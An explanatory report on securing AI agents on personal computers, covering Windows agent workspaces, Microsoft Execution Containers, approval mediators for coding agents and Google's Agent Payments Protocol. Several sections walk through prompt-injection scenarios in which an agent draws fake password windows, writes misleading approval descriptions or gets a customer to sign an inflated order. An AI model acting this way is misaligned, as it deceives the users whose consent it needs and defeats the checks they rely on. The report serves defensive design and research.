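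Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) lists six of the user's folders that an agent can ask to read and change: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. For many people, these folders hold most of the files they would mind losing. The agent can also use any program installed for all users and open any folder that all signed-in accounts can open. At first, a single setting gave agents access to all six folders. In later preview versions, Windows asks for consent by default, and the user can choose for each agent whether to allow access always, never or only after a prompt.

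The agent cannot directly reach the user's open windows, settings or stored credentials. Microsoft describes the same limits for MCP servers, the connectors that let an agent use outside tools, when they run in an agent session. But users grant file access to the host, which is the app where they talk to the agent, and every MCP server that host uses gets the same access. The customer may think that only one tool can read the bank statements when several can. Servers in one common package format, the MCP bundle, cannot run in an agent session. Windows has a setting, which Microsoft intends for testing, that lets them run with fewer protections.

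### What Windows records and what it shows

Because Copilot's programs run under the agent's account, Windows can distinguish their work from the user's. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes the same separation for other companies' agents. Windows gives the agent's session either a local identity or one from Entra, Microsoft's identity service for organisations, and attributes everything the session does to that identity. An administrator should then be able to tell whether the user or the agent deleted a file. The record would not show whether the user had asked for the deletion or a prompt injection had caused it.

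Under Microsoft's principles, Windows should also be able to verify an agent's actions with a tamper-evident log, one in which later changes leave traces. The support page lists this as an aim and does not describe it as a working feature.

While the agent works, the user can open a view of its desktop. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) explains that the user can check progress, review what Copilot has done and take over the task. Copilot may also ask for approval before a sensitive step. Like Gemini's side panel in Chrome, this view depends on the user deciding to look.

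Particle.news' *Microsoft Pushes 'Agentic' Windows Into Insider Preview* described signs outside that view: status badges on the taskbar, with previews when the user pointed at them. The badges belonged to an entry point called Ask Copilot. Windows Central's *Microsoft disables Windows 11's new "Ask Copilot" Taskbar feature* reported that Microsoft later switched off Ask Copilot while moving to a single Copilot app, so the future of the badges is unclear.

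Windows also signaled the agent's presence unintentionally. If a user tried to shut down the PC during a Copilot task, Windows could show the warning "Someone else is still using this PC." Microsoft lists this as a known issue, but the message is accurate in the sense that Windows treats the agent as another user. Naming the agent would make the warning more useful.

### Preview or finished product

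Microsoft released Copilot Actions in November 2025 to members of its Windows Insider testing programme outside the European Economic Area. Its support page, as updated in December 2025, still described the agent workspace as a preview. The workspace is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on, which enables it for everyone who uses the PC.

Microsoft has since built a more general tool, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), that lets developers confine an agent or the code it writes. Its container types include process isolation, which restricts a program inside the user's own session, and session isolation, which gives the agent a separate account and desktop, as the agent workspace does. Microsoft says session isolation reduces the risk of fake windows and of keystrokes being sent from one session to another. The first version was to support only sessions with no on-screen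 interaction.

In June 2026, Microsoft still classed session isolation as experimental and offered it only on Insider versions of Windows. It also warned that some of MXC's policies were too permissive and advised against treating any of its configurations as a security boundary yet. In October, Microsoft's announcement *Microsoft Execution Containers* declared MXC generally available. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that tools for companies to manage its process containers would follow "soon". The October release did not make the agent workspace generally available, so although Windows now contains agents, each agent on a PC does not necessarily have its own account.

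### A window that asks for a password

Suppose the customer of bank.com asks an agent to sort a folder of bank statements. One file comes from the thief and contains a prompt injection. The agent follows the injected instructions and runs a small program, which opens a window that looks like a system request for the computer's password. What the customer sees depends on where the agent is running.

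| Where the agent runs | What the customer sees | What points to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qubes, in a qube named "agent" with a red label | A password box with a red border and "agent" in the title bar | The border and the name, as long as the window is open |
| Qubes, in the customer's green "bank" qube | A password box with a green border and "bank" in the title bar | Nothing |
| Windows, in the agent workspace | Nothing on the customer's own desktop, but a password box in the view of the agent's desktop | The separate desktop, and later the agent's account in the records |
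| Windows, in the customer's own session | An ordinary password box on the customer's desktop | Nothing, unless Windows has tagged the program as the agent's |

In the first case, the customer can see the evidence before typing anything. A genuine request from Dom0 would not show a qube's name, and on Ouellet's computer only Dom0's windows were grey. The thief's program could draw a grey frame with "[Dom0]" inside its window, but the red border would still surround it. Mismatched colours did not help people spot the fake browser windows that Jackson and colleagues tested, but those colours were only decoration. A Qubes user has chosen the colours and relies on them every day. A doubtful user can also try to drag the inner window out of the red border, which works only if the window is real.

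The agent workspace instead protects the customer by keeping the false box off the desktop where they normally type passwords. The customer is still at risk when they open the agent's desktop to see why the task has stopped. A password box there would seem to explain the stop, and Microsoft invites users to take over tasks. Anything the customer types goes to a program running under the agent's account. Microsoft describes a separate desktop but no border or label for individual windows on it, so the customer has to remember whose desktop it is. The records would help an investigator work out what had happened, but only after the thief had the password.

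In the customer's own session, neither protection applies, and Ctrl+Alt+Delete helps only a customer who is already suspicious.

### Agents that use the user's own account

Many agents run in the user's own session. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* gives the example of a developer's coding agent, such as GitHub Copilot, which "runs in the user's session." Windows can tag the processes the agent starts, so the records can show more than the account name. Microsoft also plans for Entra to help separate the agent's actions from the developer's, but this was not yet available in October 2026. In November, Noureen (2026) reported in *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT* that Microsoft was adding more identity and governance features for companies.

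General-purpose agents can be even more closely tied to their users, because they need the users' files and online account credentials to do their work. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) studied OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and three similar systems. In all four, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took over the text-processing code could also get past the file access controls. Pirch and colleagues argue that a system should treat the language model as an untrusted party and check its every request, as operating systems have long done with users. Microsoft reports that parts of OpenClaw can now run in MXC on Windows.

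Qubes shows which qube a window comes from, but this doesn't distinguish an agent from its user if they share a qube. Windows can show which account performed an action, but this doesn't help if the agent uses its user's account. The two methods would work well together. Windows already tracks which account each program runs under, so it could draw that account's name around every window. Users could then recognise an agent's password box on any Windows desktop, provided the agent had its own account.

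MXC offers a partial remedy for agents that stay in the user's account. Its settings include control over the clipboard, the display and access to graphical windows, so a developer could stop the code an agent writes from opening a password box. But if only that code runs in a container, the agent remains in the user's session, where it can display messages and ask for approval like any other program.

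## Coding agents: who writes the approval request

Many coding agents ask for approval before a risky step, such as deleting files, but the agent itself may write the description that the user approves. In Anthropic's example from its coding agent, Claude Code, the request contains the line "Run the test suite", the command `npm test` and a choice of answers. According to Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, the language model supplies both the command and the description. The computer runs only the command, so a wrong description causes no error.

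Researchers have shown that an attacker who controls an agent can falsify such descriptions. An honest agent can also describe a step too vaguely for the user to judge it.

Claude Code reduces the risk by showing the command as well, and the program around the model, not the model, enforces the user's permission rules. But the user still has to understand the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports, found that approval requests show commands but not their effects on the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

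### What you see is what you sign

Designers of digital signatures faced this problem before AI agents existed. A person who signs a contract electronically reads it on a screen, but the signature covers the bits in the file. If the software displays one text and signs another, the person has signed something they never read. Engineers call the rule that the two must match "what you see is what you sign". Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call the phrase "intrinsically wrong", because nobody sees the bits, only one possible representation of them. The signer has to trust the software that produces that representation.

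Estonians have created hundreds of millions of signatures with their ID cards. *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture* explains that when they sign through a browser, the service sends only a hash, a short fingerprint of the document, for them to sign. The signature is valid only for the document with that fingerprint, but the signer cannot check which document that is.

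Hardware wallets come closer to the rule. These small devices store the keys to a person's cryptocurrency and sign transactions. The manufacturer Ledger says a secure chip inside the wallet drives its screen directly, so malware on the connected computer cannot change what the screen shows.

Even a trustworthy screen helps little if the user cannot understand what it shows. Ledger's *Clear Signing overview* uses the term "blind signing" for approving raw transaction data that the wallet cannot translate. Ledger's remedy was an open standard, ERC-7730. Developers of a service publish a file that wallets use to show the recipient and amount of its transactions in plain language. In May 2026 Ledger handed the standard to the Ethereum Foundation so that no single company would control the collection of files. If a service has no such file, Ledger's device falls back to blind signing. Ledger says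 that a change the signer could not see on a hardware device contributed to the loss at the exchange Bybit in 2025.

### Consent Integrity

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, applies the same rule to AI agents and calls the result Consent Integrity. A trusted component, the mediator, stands between the agent and the computer, and every consequential action has to pass through it. Weng writes A for the action and R(A) for the description that the mediator shows the user. A system has Consent Integrity if it meets four conditions:

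1. Truthful rendering: the mediator works out R(A) from the action itself and not from anything the agent has written about it.
2. Faithfulness: R(A) includes every fact that matters for security. These include where the action sends data, whether it runs code from the internet, reads passwords or deletes anything irreversibly, and whether it gains extra privileges or changes files outside the project folder.
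3. Trusted path: the agent cannot draw the request, cover it or answer it.
4. Binding to execution: no other action can run under the approval for A.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to free some space in a project folder. The agent prepares a command that deletes three files and describes it as "tidying up". The mediator ignores this description, reads the command and displays its own:

> Permanently deletes 3 files: build/old.zip, build/test.log, notes/ideas.txt

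The agent's description is not exactly false, but the developer can't tell from it that the notes are among the files. The mediator's list shows that they are, so the developer refuses. The agent then proposes to delete only the two files in the build folder, and the developer approves.

The mediator stores this approval under a hash of the action. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and with a modern one nobody can, in practice, find two texts that share a fingerprint. If A is the deletion of the two files, the mediator stores H(A). When the agent submits an action B, the mediator calculates H(B) and runs B only if

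H(B) = H(A)

If B also deletes the notes, the fingerprints differ and the mediator refuses.

This rule does not limit how often A can run. If the developer later creates a new build/test.log, the old approval would still match a command to delete it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a gateway for approving agents' actions that solves this by giving each approval an expiry time and accepting it only once.

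### What the fingerprint has to cover

A designer also has to decide what counts as the action. In the command "rm build/\*", the star stands for every file in the build folder. If the mediator hashes only the command text, H(A) stays the same when someone adds a file to the folder after the approval. If it hashes the list of files, H(A) changes and the agent has to ask again.

A command that runs a script poses the same problem, because the script can change while the command stays the same. In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) measured how often this happens in 20 public software repositories. In each one, Hossen chose a file that someone might approve, such as a set of deployment instructions, and identified the other files that the computer would read when following it. Of the 542 recorded updates that changed at least one of these files, including the chosen file,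 296 (54.6%) left the chosen file unchanged. These updates were ordinary development with no attacker involved, but an approval tied only to the chosen file would have remained valid after all 296.

Hossen proposes binding an approval to exactly the files that the run is set up to read. A standing approval would then lapse at about one update in ten. Binding it to the whole repository would be simpler, but the approval would then lapse at every update.

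Drawing up the list of files is hard. Hossen had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI produce approval records. The agents calculated the hash correctly in 61 of 62 cases but listed up to five different sets of files for the same task. Hossen concludes that the program checking the approval should calculate the hash itself and take the list from a source it can verify, such as the deployment tool's record of what it reads.

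When a Claude Code user chooses "don't ask again" for npm test, the saved rule matches the text of the command. Saved approvals don't cover files, so the rule still applies after someone rewrites the tests.

### Two difficulties special to agents

Weng argues that agents add two difficulties to the older problem. One is that the user cannot trust the party describing the action. A hardware wallet avoids this because its secure chip produces the description, even though the connected computer may be compromised. A coding agent both chooses the action and explains it, so a trustworthy explanation has to come from somewhere else.

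The agent's own account can be useful because it may give the reason for a step, which a mediator cannot read from the command. Weng would show this account labeled as untrusted. Kodathala and colleagues tried a similar layout with simulated approvers. An approver programmed to believe the agent let 54% of attacks through, even with the true details displayed beside the agent's text. When the researchers removed the text, the figure fell to 5%. This result follows largely from how they programmed the approver, but it shows that the label works only if users base their decision on the mediator's description.

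The other difficulty is that a mediator detects low-level events, such as a program starting or a connection to a server, and has to translate them into terms a person understands, such as "deletes your notes". No software can do this for every action. For example, a mediator may be able to tell very little about what a program will do if the program exists only as machine code.

Weng therefore relaxes the faithfulness condition. The mediator reports every relevant fact that it can reliably extract. If it cannot classify something, it labels it "uninspectable" or high-risk. The user may then have to decide without an explanation, but knows that one is missing. This is meant to prevent any risky action from running without a specific warning or one of these labels. Similarly, Claude Code asks about commands that it cannot fully parse or that exceed 10,000 characters instead of assuming they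 are harmless.

Classical signing has the same translation problem, known as blind signing, so Weng overstates the difference by saying it has no counterpart there. Wallets solve it with translation files from the developers of the services involved. The problem is much larger for a coding agent because it can run any program on the computer, while a simple payment has only a recipient and an amount.

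### Testing the prototype

Weng wrote a prototype in about 500 lines of Python. It converts each command to a standard form, reads any local script the command would run, and tracks where files came from. If the agent writes a script and the prototype classifies it as harmless, the script can run later without an approval request. A program from the internet triggers a warning. The prototype requests approval only for actions that it classifies as risky or cannot inspect.

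Weng assumed the trusted path and did not build it. The prototype also cannot force every action through the mediator. Weng tested it with a simple stand-in for an agent, not a commercial product, and without human participants. The results therefore measure how well the software analyses commands, but not whether users would understand its descriptions or make better decisions.

For the main tests, Weng used two public catalogues. GTFOBins collects ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, and Weng derived 1,330 risky commands from it. The other, tldr-pages, contains 28,798 examples of normal use.

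| What the prototype did | Risky commands | Ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Asked, naming a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Asked, marking the command "uninspectable" | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Let the command pass without asking | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The prototype flagged 90.0% of the risky commands, but in about two-thirds of those cases it could report only that it could not inspect the command. It requested approval for ordinary commands slightly more often than for risky ones, so a user could infer almost nothing about the danger from a request alone. Requests that named a danger were more informative, because they were more than three times as common among risky commands as among ordinary ones.

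The prototype did better on cases that Weng had written. It flagged all 22 harmful ones, let all 10 harmless ones pass, and refused all three attempts to switch the action after approval. Weng warns against relying on this score, because an earlier version also missed nothing in Weng's own cases while letting through common forms of misuse. Weng instead trusts the 10.0% figure from the independent catalogue.

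### One list behind both kinds of error

Both sets of figures depend on a trust list of programs whose actions may pass without an approval request if the analysis finds nothing wrong. All 133 risky commands that passed unflagged used a program on this list. Most of the ordinary commands marked "uninspectable" used a program not on it.

Suppose Weng added a text editor to the list. The developer would no longer have to approve every routine use of the editor, but a harmful use that the analysis failed to recognise would also go through without approval. If Weng removed the editor, the harmful use would be flagged, along with every routine one. If the list were empty, almost every risky action would be flagged, but the developer would have to approve nearly everything the agent did.

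Better analysis can reduce one type of error without changing the list. Weng extended the prototype to recognise more attempts to read credentials or write outside the project folder, and the share of risky commands that passed unflagged fell from 15.0% to 10.0%. But Weng thinks a mediator that only examines actions before they run will always face this trade-off. Avoiding it would probably require monitoring programs as they run.

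The percentages do not predict how many requests a developer would see in a day. The catalogue of ordinary commands covers more than 6,500 tools, many of them rare, while an agent on a typical project probably uses a few dozen repeatedly. If those few dozen tools are on the trust list, the developer would see far fewer requests than the test suggests. Most of the remaining risk would then come from those same tools.

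### A phone as the trusted path

Kodathala and colleagues built one version of the trusted path that Weng had assumed. Their gateway runs on a separate computer that the agent cannot control. It writes a description of the action from the actual request and shows it on the user's phone. If the user approves, a passkey on the phone signs a message tied to the action's hash, and the gateway runs only the action it has stored. The signature approves only that action, just as a passkey signature is normally valid for only one sign-in.

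The researchers used Tamarin, a tool for analysing security protocols, to prove that the gateway runs only what the user approved, and only once. The proof that the user approved the action depends on three assumptions: the user decides from the gateway's description and not the agent's, nobody else can register the first passkey, and the page on the phone shows the action that the passkey is about to sign. The third assumption matters because the phone's passkey system signs a hash without showing the action it represents. Someone who controlled the page could put the user in the same position as the Estonian signers.

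In the experiments, the phone gave no measurable advantage over a confirmation that trusted software drew on the agent's own computer. However, the attackers controlled only the agent and not the computer's display, and a separate device is meant for cases where they control both. On Qubes OS, where Dom0 draws its own windows and the agent cannot access them, a confirmation on the same screen might be enough.

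### Who answers the requests

Accurate approval requests protect only users who read them, and developers often don't, just as people often don't read the address bar. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully checked most or all of the code an agent wrote. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

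Wu and colleagues also found that developers who inspected line-by-line lists of changes were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands, without scrutiny. These developers may simply be more careful. But the finding fits the idea behind the mediator's list of files, which is to give developers something definite to check.

Even a clear approval request seems to leave much to the user's judgment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people with no professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The requests described each action without recommending approval. Participants who had to decide on every action separately still allowed 40.3% of the actions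 that overreached. These approvals were not necessarily all mistakes, since some participants may have welcomed the extra help and no real files or money were at stake.

Anthropic has responded to the number of approval requests by having software review most of them. In Claude Code's auto mode, actions are reviewed not by the user but by a classifier, a model that sorts them into acceptable and unacceptable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives confirmation fatigue as the reason. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that auto mode would be the standard setting on several plans.

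A model that approves actions also needs an accurate description of them. Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 language models to judge a set of harmful requests. The models refused 30% of them when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw the gateway's. They refused no harmless requests with the agent's description, but 16% with the gateway's. Most of these refusals were due to a flaw in the test, which used placeholder text where a real message would have been. The models objected to sending the placeholder. Without those cases, they would have refused about 2% of harmless requests.

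## The Agent Payments Protocol: a consent screen that no language model may run

A purchase is easier to describe than a computer command because the item, seller and price cover most of what a buyer needs to know. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets an AI agent prove to a shop and the companies handling the payment that its user agreed to a purchase. The user must give that agreement on a screen that no language model runs.

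According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, preventing prompt injection is infeasible at present. AP2 therefore treats every agent and every language model as a potential attacker, and lets no language model run the consent screen.

### Five roles

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work of a purchase among five roles.

| Role | What it does | Language model |
|---|---|---|
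| Shopping Agent | Finds products, fills the basket and makes the purchase | Expected |
| Merchant | Signs the final order and completes the sale | Allowed |
| Credential Provider, such as a digital wallet | Releases a token that pays from the user's card or account | Allowed |
| Merchant Payment Processor | Processes the payment for the merchant | Allowed |
| Trusted Surface | Shows the user the terms, obtains consent and creates the signed record | Forbidden |

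Three of these roles may use a language model to communicate, but every role must do its checking in ordinary code. For example, a shop's chatbot can discuss shoes with the agent, while a conventional program checks the order against the customer's permission.

The Trusted Surface has a different task because it shows something to a person, and no other party sees the screen. If a language model drew the screen, a prompt injection could make it display $20 while the customer approved $200. Later checks would not catch this, because the signature for $200 would be valid.

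### Approving a finished order

AP2 calls its signed records mandates. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate shows the Credential Provider and the payment processor how much the agent may pay and to whom.

In the direct mode, the customer is present and approves the final order:

1. The customer asks for a product, and the agent fills a basket at the merchant.
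2. The merchant writes the final order and signs it, so nobody else can change the items or the price unnoticed.
3. The agent selects a payment method, drafts both mandates and passes them to the Trusted Surface.
4. The Trusted Surface shows the terms. The customer confirms, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the surface signs the mandates.
5. The agent takes the Payment Mandate to the Credential Provider, which checks it and issues a payment token.
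6. The agent gives the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the order and starts the payment.
7. The processor checks that the token belongs to this order. The merchant and the processor then send signed receipts.

Each mandate contains a hash of the order. If C is the order with the merchant's signature and H is the hash function, then

H(C) = the hash in the Checkout Mandate = the hash in the Payment Mandate

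The merchant refuses the sale if the hashes differ. According to AP2, an ordinary online checkout can often replace this mode, since the customer is there to approve the order anyway.

### Setting limits in advance

Version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026, added an autonomous mode for purchases in the customer's absence. The customer cannot approve the order, because it doesn't exist yet, and approves a set of limits instead:

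1. The agent tells the customer what it understands the task to be and drafts "open" mandates containing the limits. It includes its own public key.
2. The Trusted Surface shows the limits, the customer confirms, and the surface signs. The customer can then leave.
3. The agent finds a suitable product, and the merchant signs an order for it.
4. The agent writes "closed" mandates for that order and signs them with its private key. Each one contains a hash of the open mandate it relies on.
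5. The agent presents the open and closed mandates together. The other parties check both signatures and whether the purchase is within the limits.

An open mandate is thus a delegation that only one particular agent can use. A merchant that is unsure whether an order meets the mandate's limits can ask that the customer return and approve it directly.

### A pair of shoes for under $200

The documentation includes sample data for a pair of gold trainers in a women's size 9. The customer allows the agent to buy one pair, from one named shop, for up to $200, and the permission expires after an hour. The agent finds the shoes at that shop for $199.

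| Party | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Merchant | The signatures on the Checkout Mandates are valid, the customer allowed this shop and this shoe, the order is for one pair, and the hash matches the latest order |
| Credential Provider | The signatures on the Payment Mandates are valid, $199 is within the $200 limit, and the customer allowed payment to this shop |
| Merchant Payment Processor | The payment token belongs to this order |

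The price limit is in the Payment Mandate, so the shop need not learn the most the customer would pay, though it might if it processes its own payments. If the price rises to $210, the Credential Provider returns an error instead of a token. The purchase also fails if the agent presents the mandates after the hour is up.

Suppose a thief copies the open mandates and gives them to another agent. The customer's approval is genuine, but the second agent must also sign the order with the private key that matches the public key in the mandates. It does not have that key, so the check fails. The thief cannot substitute a different public key, because changing the open mandates would invalidate the signature on them.

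The key does not help if a prompt injection misleads the customer's own agent. Version 0.2 defines limits on the shop and the items but none on the delivery address. A misled agent could buy the right shoes at the right price and send them to the thief, as in the earlier kettle example. An address limit could prevent this, because developers can define further limits and a party that doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as failed.

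The agent might also sign two orders for $199 each. To prevent this, AP2 requires the agent's ordinary code to wait for a rejection before it tries again. The payment companies may refuse overlapping orders but don't have to, so the protection depends partly on the software that the protocol is meant to restrain.

An hour is also too short for some tasks AP2 is meant for. Another example in the documentation is an instruction to buy shoes when the price falls below $100, which could take weeks. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that allows the agent to finish and advises developers to let customers manage active permissions.

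### What the signatures prove in a dispute

If the customer later disputes the purchase, the card network can collect both mandates and both receipts. It recalculates the hash of the order and checks that both mandates refer to that hash and that each receipt matches its mandate. If the shop sent different shoes, its signature shows what it promised. If the agent paid $210, the records show that the Credential Provider should have refused.

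A claim that the customer never agreed is harder to settle. According to the documentation, the records are evidence of what the user saw, but this is true only if the screen followed the rule "what you see is what you sign". *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an attacker controls a signing key, a valid signature proves only that someone used the key.

A sample request in AP2's documentation shows how the confirmation screen and the signed data could differ. One part of the request contains the screen's text, which describes the purchase of a rabbit for $150, and another contains the mandates for signature. The agent supplies both, so a misled agent could write $150 in the first and attach an order for $1,500 in the second. AP2 requires the Trusted Surface to display the content of the mandates, and a careful developer would build the screen from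 them alone, but the documentation does not describe a check that the two parts agree.

The strength of the evidence also depends on whose key made the signature. In one arrangement, the Trusted Surface uses a credential that an outside organisation, such as a bank, has issued to the customer. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after the customer consents on that company's screen, so the signature is the company's own claim that the customer agreed. AP2 leaves it to others to decide who is liable and how long to keep the records.

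### Recognising the genuine screen

Unlike the address bar, the Trusted Surface appears only when an agent needs consent, so a forger can show a fake one when a user might expect the real one, as can also happen with the assistant sidebar.

The screen also has no fixed place or appearance, because it can belong to a browser, a phone's operating system, a wallet, a bank's app or the shopping app itself.

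Unlike the address bar, which shows something the browser has checked, the Trusted Surface displays what the agent has drafted. In the direct mode, the merchant's signature at least fixes the items and the price. In the autonomous mode, the limits depend on how the agent understood the customer's request, and only the customer can tell whether they are right.

Neither AP2's current documentation nor an older companion page, *Privacy and Security*, explains how a customer can tell a genuine Trusted Surface from a copy. The documentation calls the Trusted Surface a screen that all parties trust, but this is a standard for developers and doesn't help customers recognize the screen.

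As with other fake prompts, approving a copy of the consent screen doesn't authorise a purchase, but an attacker can still use the copy to ask for a card number or a wallet PIN. Aviv and colleagues also describe an attack in which the customer approves a decoy but signs the real mandate underneath it. The decoy might offer socks for $20 while the customer's fingerprint authorises the $199 shoes.

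The protection therefore depends on which software draws the screen. A phone's operating system can stop a shopping app from altering a consent screen that the system draws, but a panel inside the app has only the protection its developer has built. AP2 recommends using the Digital Credentials API where it is available. Browsers and phones can use this API to pass a request to the customer's wallet.

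### When one company plays every role

AP2 allows one company to take several of the roles, or all five. A large online shop could provide the agent, the consent screen, the wallet and the payment processing, and would then check its own signatures on its own orders.

Separating the consent screen from the agent would still help against prompt injection but not against a dishonest company, as with Chrome and Gemini. AP2 requires a company that signs for its customers to keep the agent away from the signing key, so a misled agent could not approve its own purchase. But outsiders cannot tell from the records whether the screen appeared.

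Customers would be better protected if bank.com issued the credential and showed the consent screen in its own app, while other companies supplied the agent and the shop. A dishonest shop would then have to deceive the bank's software as well as the customer. AP2 permits this arrangement but does not require it.

### Attacks that leave the signatures valid

Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats to version 0.2 and demonstrated attacks on a system they had built. In one scenario, a customer wants a camera for no more than $50. A component of the agent should warn the customer if the draft limits exceed the request, but an update has made its instructions too lenient. A dishonest merchant then claims in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom" and that the payee will be known only at checkout. The agent drafts a limit of $80 and names no payee.

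The Trusted Surface displays both facts accurately. The customer, who has had no warning, accepts the merchant's explanation and approves, and the merchant charges $80 for the camera. The researchers tested this without human participants, so the test shows that the software allows the attack but not how many customers would agree.

Under the proposed remedy, the Trusted Surface would show the exact maximum, indicate that no payee is named, and reject a limit above the customer's own unless the customer explicitly authorises it. The surface would need to get the customer's limit from somewhere other than the agent. Most simply, the customer could type "$50" directly into the surface.

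The researchers rated eight threats as high risk, and none of the eight involves a copied or hijacked consent screen. This partly reflects their scoring method:

score = 0.97 × (S + A) / 2

S is the threat's conventional severity, and A is how much features of AI agents, such as autonomy and tool use, make it worse, both out of 10. Reusing an old mandate scored 8.9 on S but only 4 on A in the simplest set-up, which gave it a medium rating of 6.3. An attack on a screen that runs without a language model would also tend to score low on A and so get a lower rating, even if it cost the customer just as much.

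Software can also mistake a lookalike name for the real one. In another demonstration, an agent accepted an address at "ap2-protoco1.org", with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, and switched to the older version of AP2, which has weaker defences. An exact comparison with the real name would have prevented this.

Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, used the protocol-analysis tool Tamarin and found ten previously undocumented problems in AP2. One concerns how AP2's published code checks whether a shop is on the customer's list. The code compares identification numbers only if both the shop and the list entry have one. Otherwise it compares names and websites, so a different shop that gives the same name and website can pass. Some sample lists in AP2's documentation omit the number, even though it is compulsory, so developers could easily omit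 it too. The researchers tested the published code, not a live service, and note that later payment checks might catch the substitution.

### The FIDO Alliance and the first pilots

Google has handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. Lumar, a website analysis company, dates the handover to April 2026. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says Mastercard also contributed Verifiable Intent, a system it developed with Google. AP2 sets out how a customer's permission passes between the parties, while Verifiable Intent turns that permission into evidence that a bank or card network can check without relying on the agent company's private logs. Verifiable Intent ties the customer to a cryptographic key, records the limits of the permission and shows each party only the details it needs. It can also work with other protocols.

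The alliance's Payments Technical Working Group is developing common standards for such payments. Kaushik expects the standards to leave companies free to compete on user experience. If that includes the consent screen, its appearance may continue to vary between companies.

Other groups are working on the same problem. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), it would let the companies involved in a card payment find out what the consumer had authorised. McConvey's *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (2026) reports that FIDO and a project called WE BUILD see the European Union's digital identity wallets as a foundation for trust in shopping agents. Such a wallet could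 also serve as the Trusted Surface, and people who already used it for other purposes would at least know what it looked like.

AP2 has seen little use. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment to test, and Lumar knew of no verified production use by another company as of 28 July 2026. Agents already make payments in other ways, such as through x402, a protocol that attaches a payment to a web request. Jiang and colleagues give its reported volume as more than 75 million transactions in 30 days. But without a working AP2 service, nobody can yet measure how often customers read the Trusted Surface or whether they would notice a copy.

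The shop also needs to know who it is dealing with. Andrew Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that it was still unclear who or what is behind an agent's transaction, and how anyone could confirm it.

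## Signed requests and Amazon v. Perplexity: telling a website that an agent is acting

An online shop receives only the messages a customer's device sends over the network and cannot see the customer's screen. These messages can look the same whether the customer or the customer's agent sent them. The shop may want to know which it was so that it can limit how fast an agent loads pages, ask the customer to confirm an unusual order, or refuse agents altogether. Amazon went to court to block Perplexity's agent.

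### The evidence a website already has

A browser sends a line of text called the User-Agent with every request, naming the browser and the operating system. The sender writes this line and nobody checks it, so it is no better as evidence of identity than the title in a browser tab. A program can send the same text as Google Chrome to pass for a person, and a thief's program can send the name of an agent that the shop trusts.

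Honest agents may also have a reason to look like an ordinary browser. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that an agent built on Chromium may need to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly. Sites use the same User-Agent header to decide how to lay out a page and to identify who is requesting it, and an agent may not be able to serve both purposes.

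Network addresses are harder to fake, because the site sends its replies to them. Some companies publish the addresses their agents use, so that sites can check requests against them. But many agents run on machines rented from a cloud company, which owns the addresses, and little connects an address to the firm renting it. An address may also have a bad reputation from earlier use. A company can buy its own block of addresses, but this is expensive and takes specialist knowledge. And if an agent works inside the customer's browser, as Gemini does in Chrome, its requests come from the customer's address.

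The company behind an agent could instead agree on a password with each site. This can work between a few partners, but no company can do it with every site its agent might visit.

### A signed request

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing a stronger method called Web Bot Auth, in which the agent signs its requests. The IETF's record shows that its working group adopted Meunier and Major's draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), on 1 September 2026. Meunier works at Cloudflare, whose services filter traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. The draft is not yet a standard and may still change.

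Suppose the company behind a shopping agent publishes its public keys at assistant.example. When the agent opens the page for a kettle, it sends a request like this one, with the long values shortened:

```
GET /kettles/42 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
                 created=1790000000;expires=1790003600;
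                 keyid="poqk...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:jdq0...:
```

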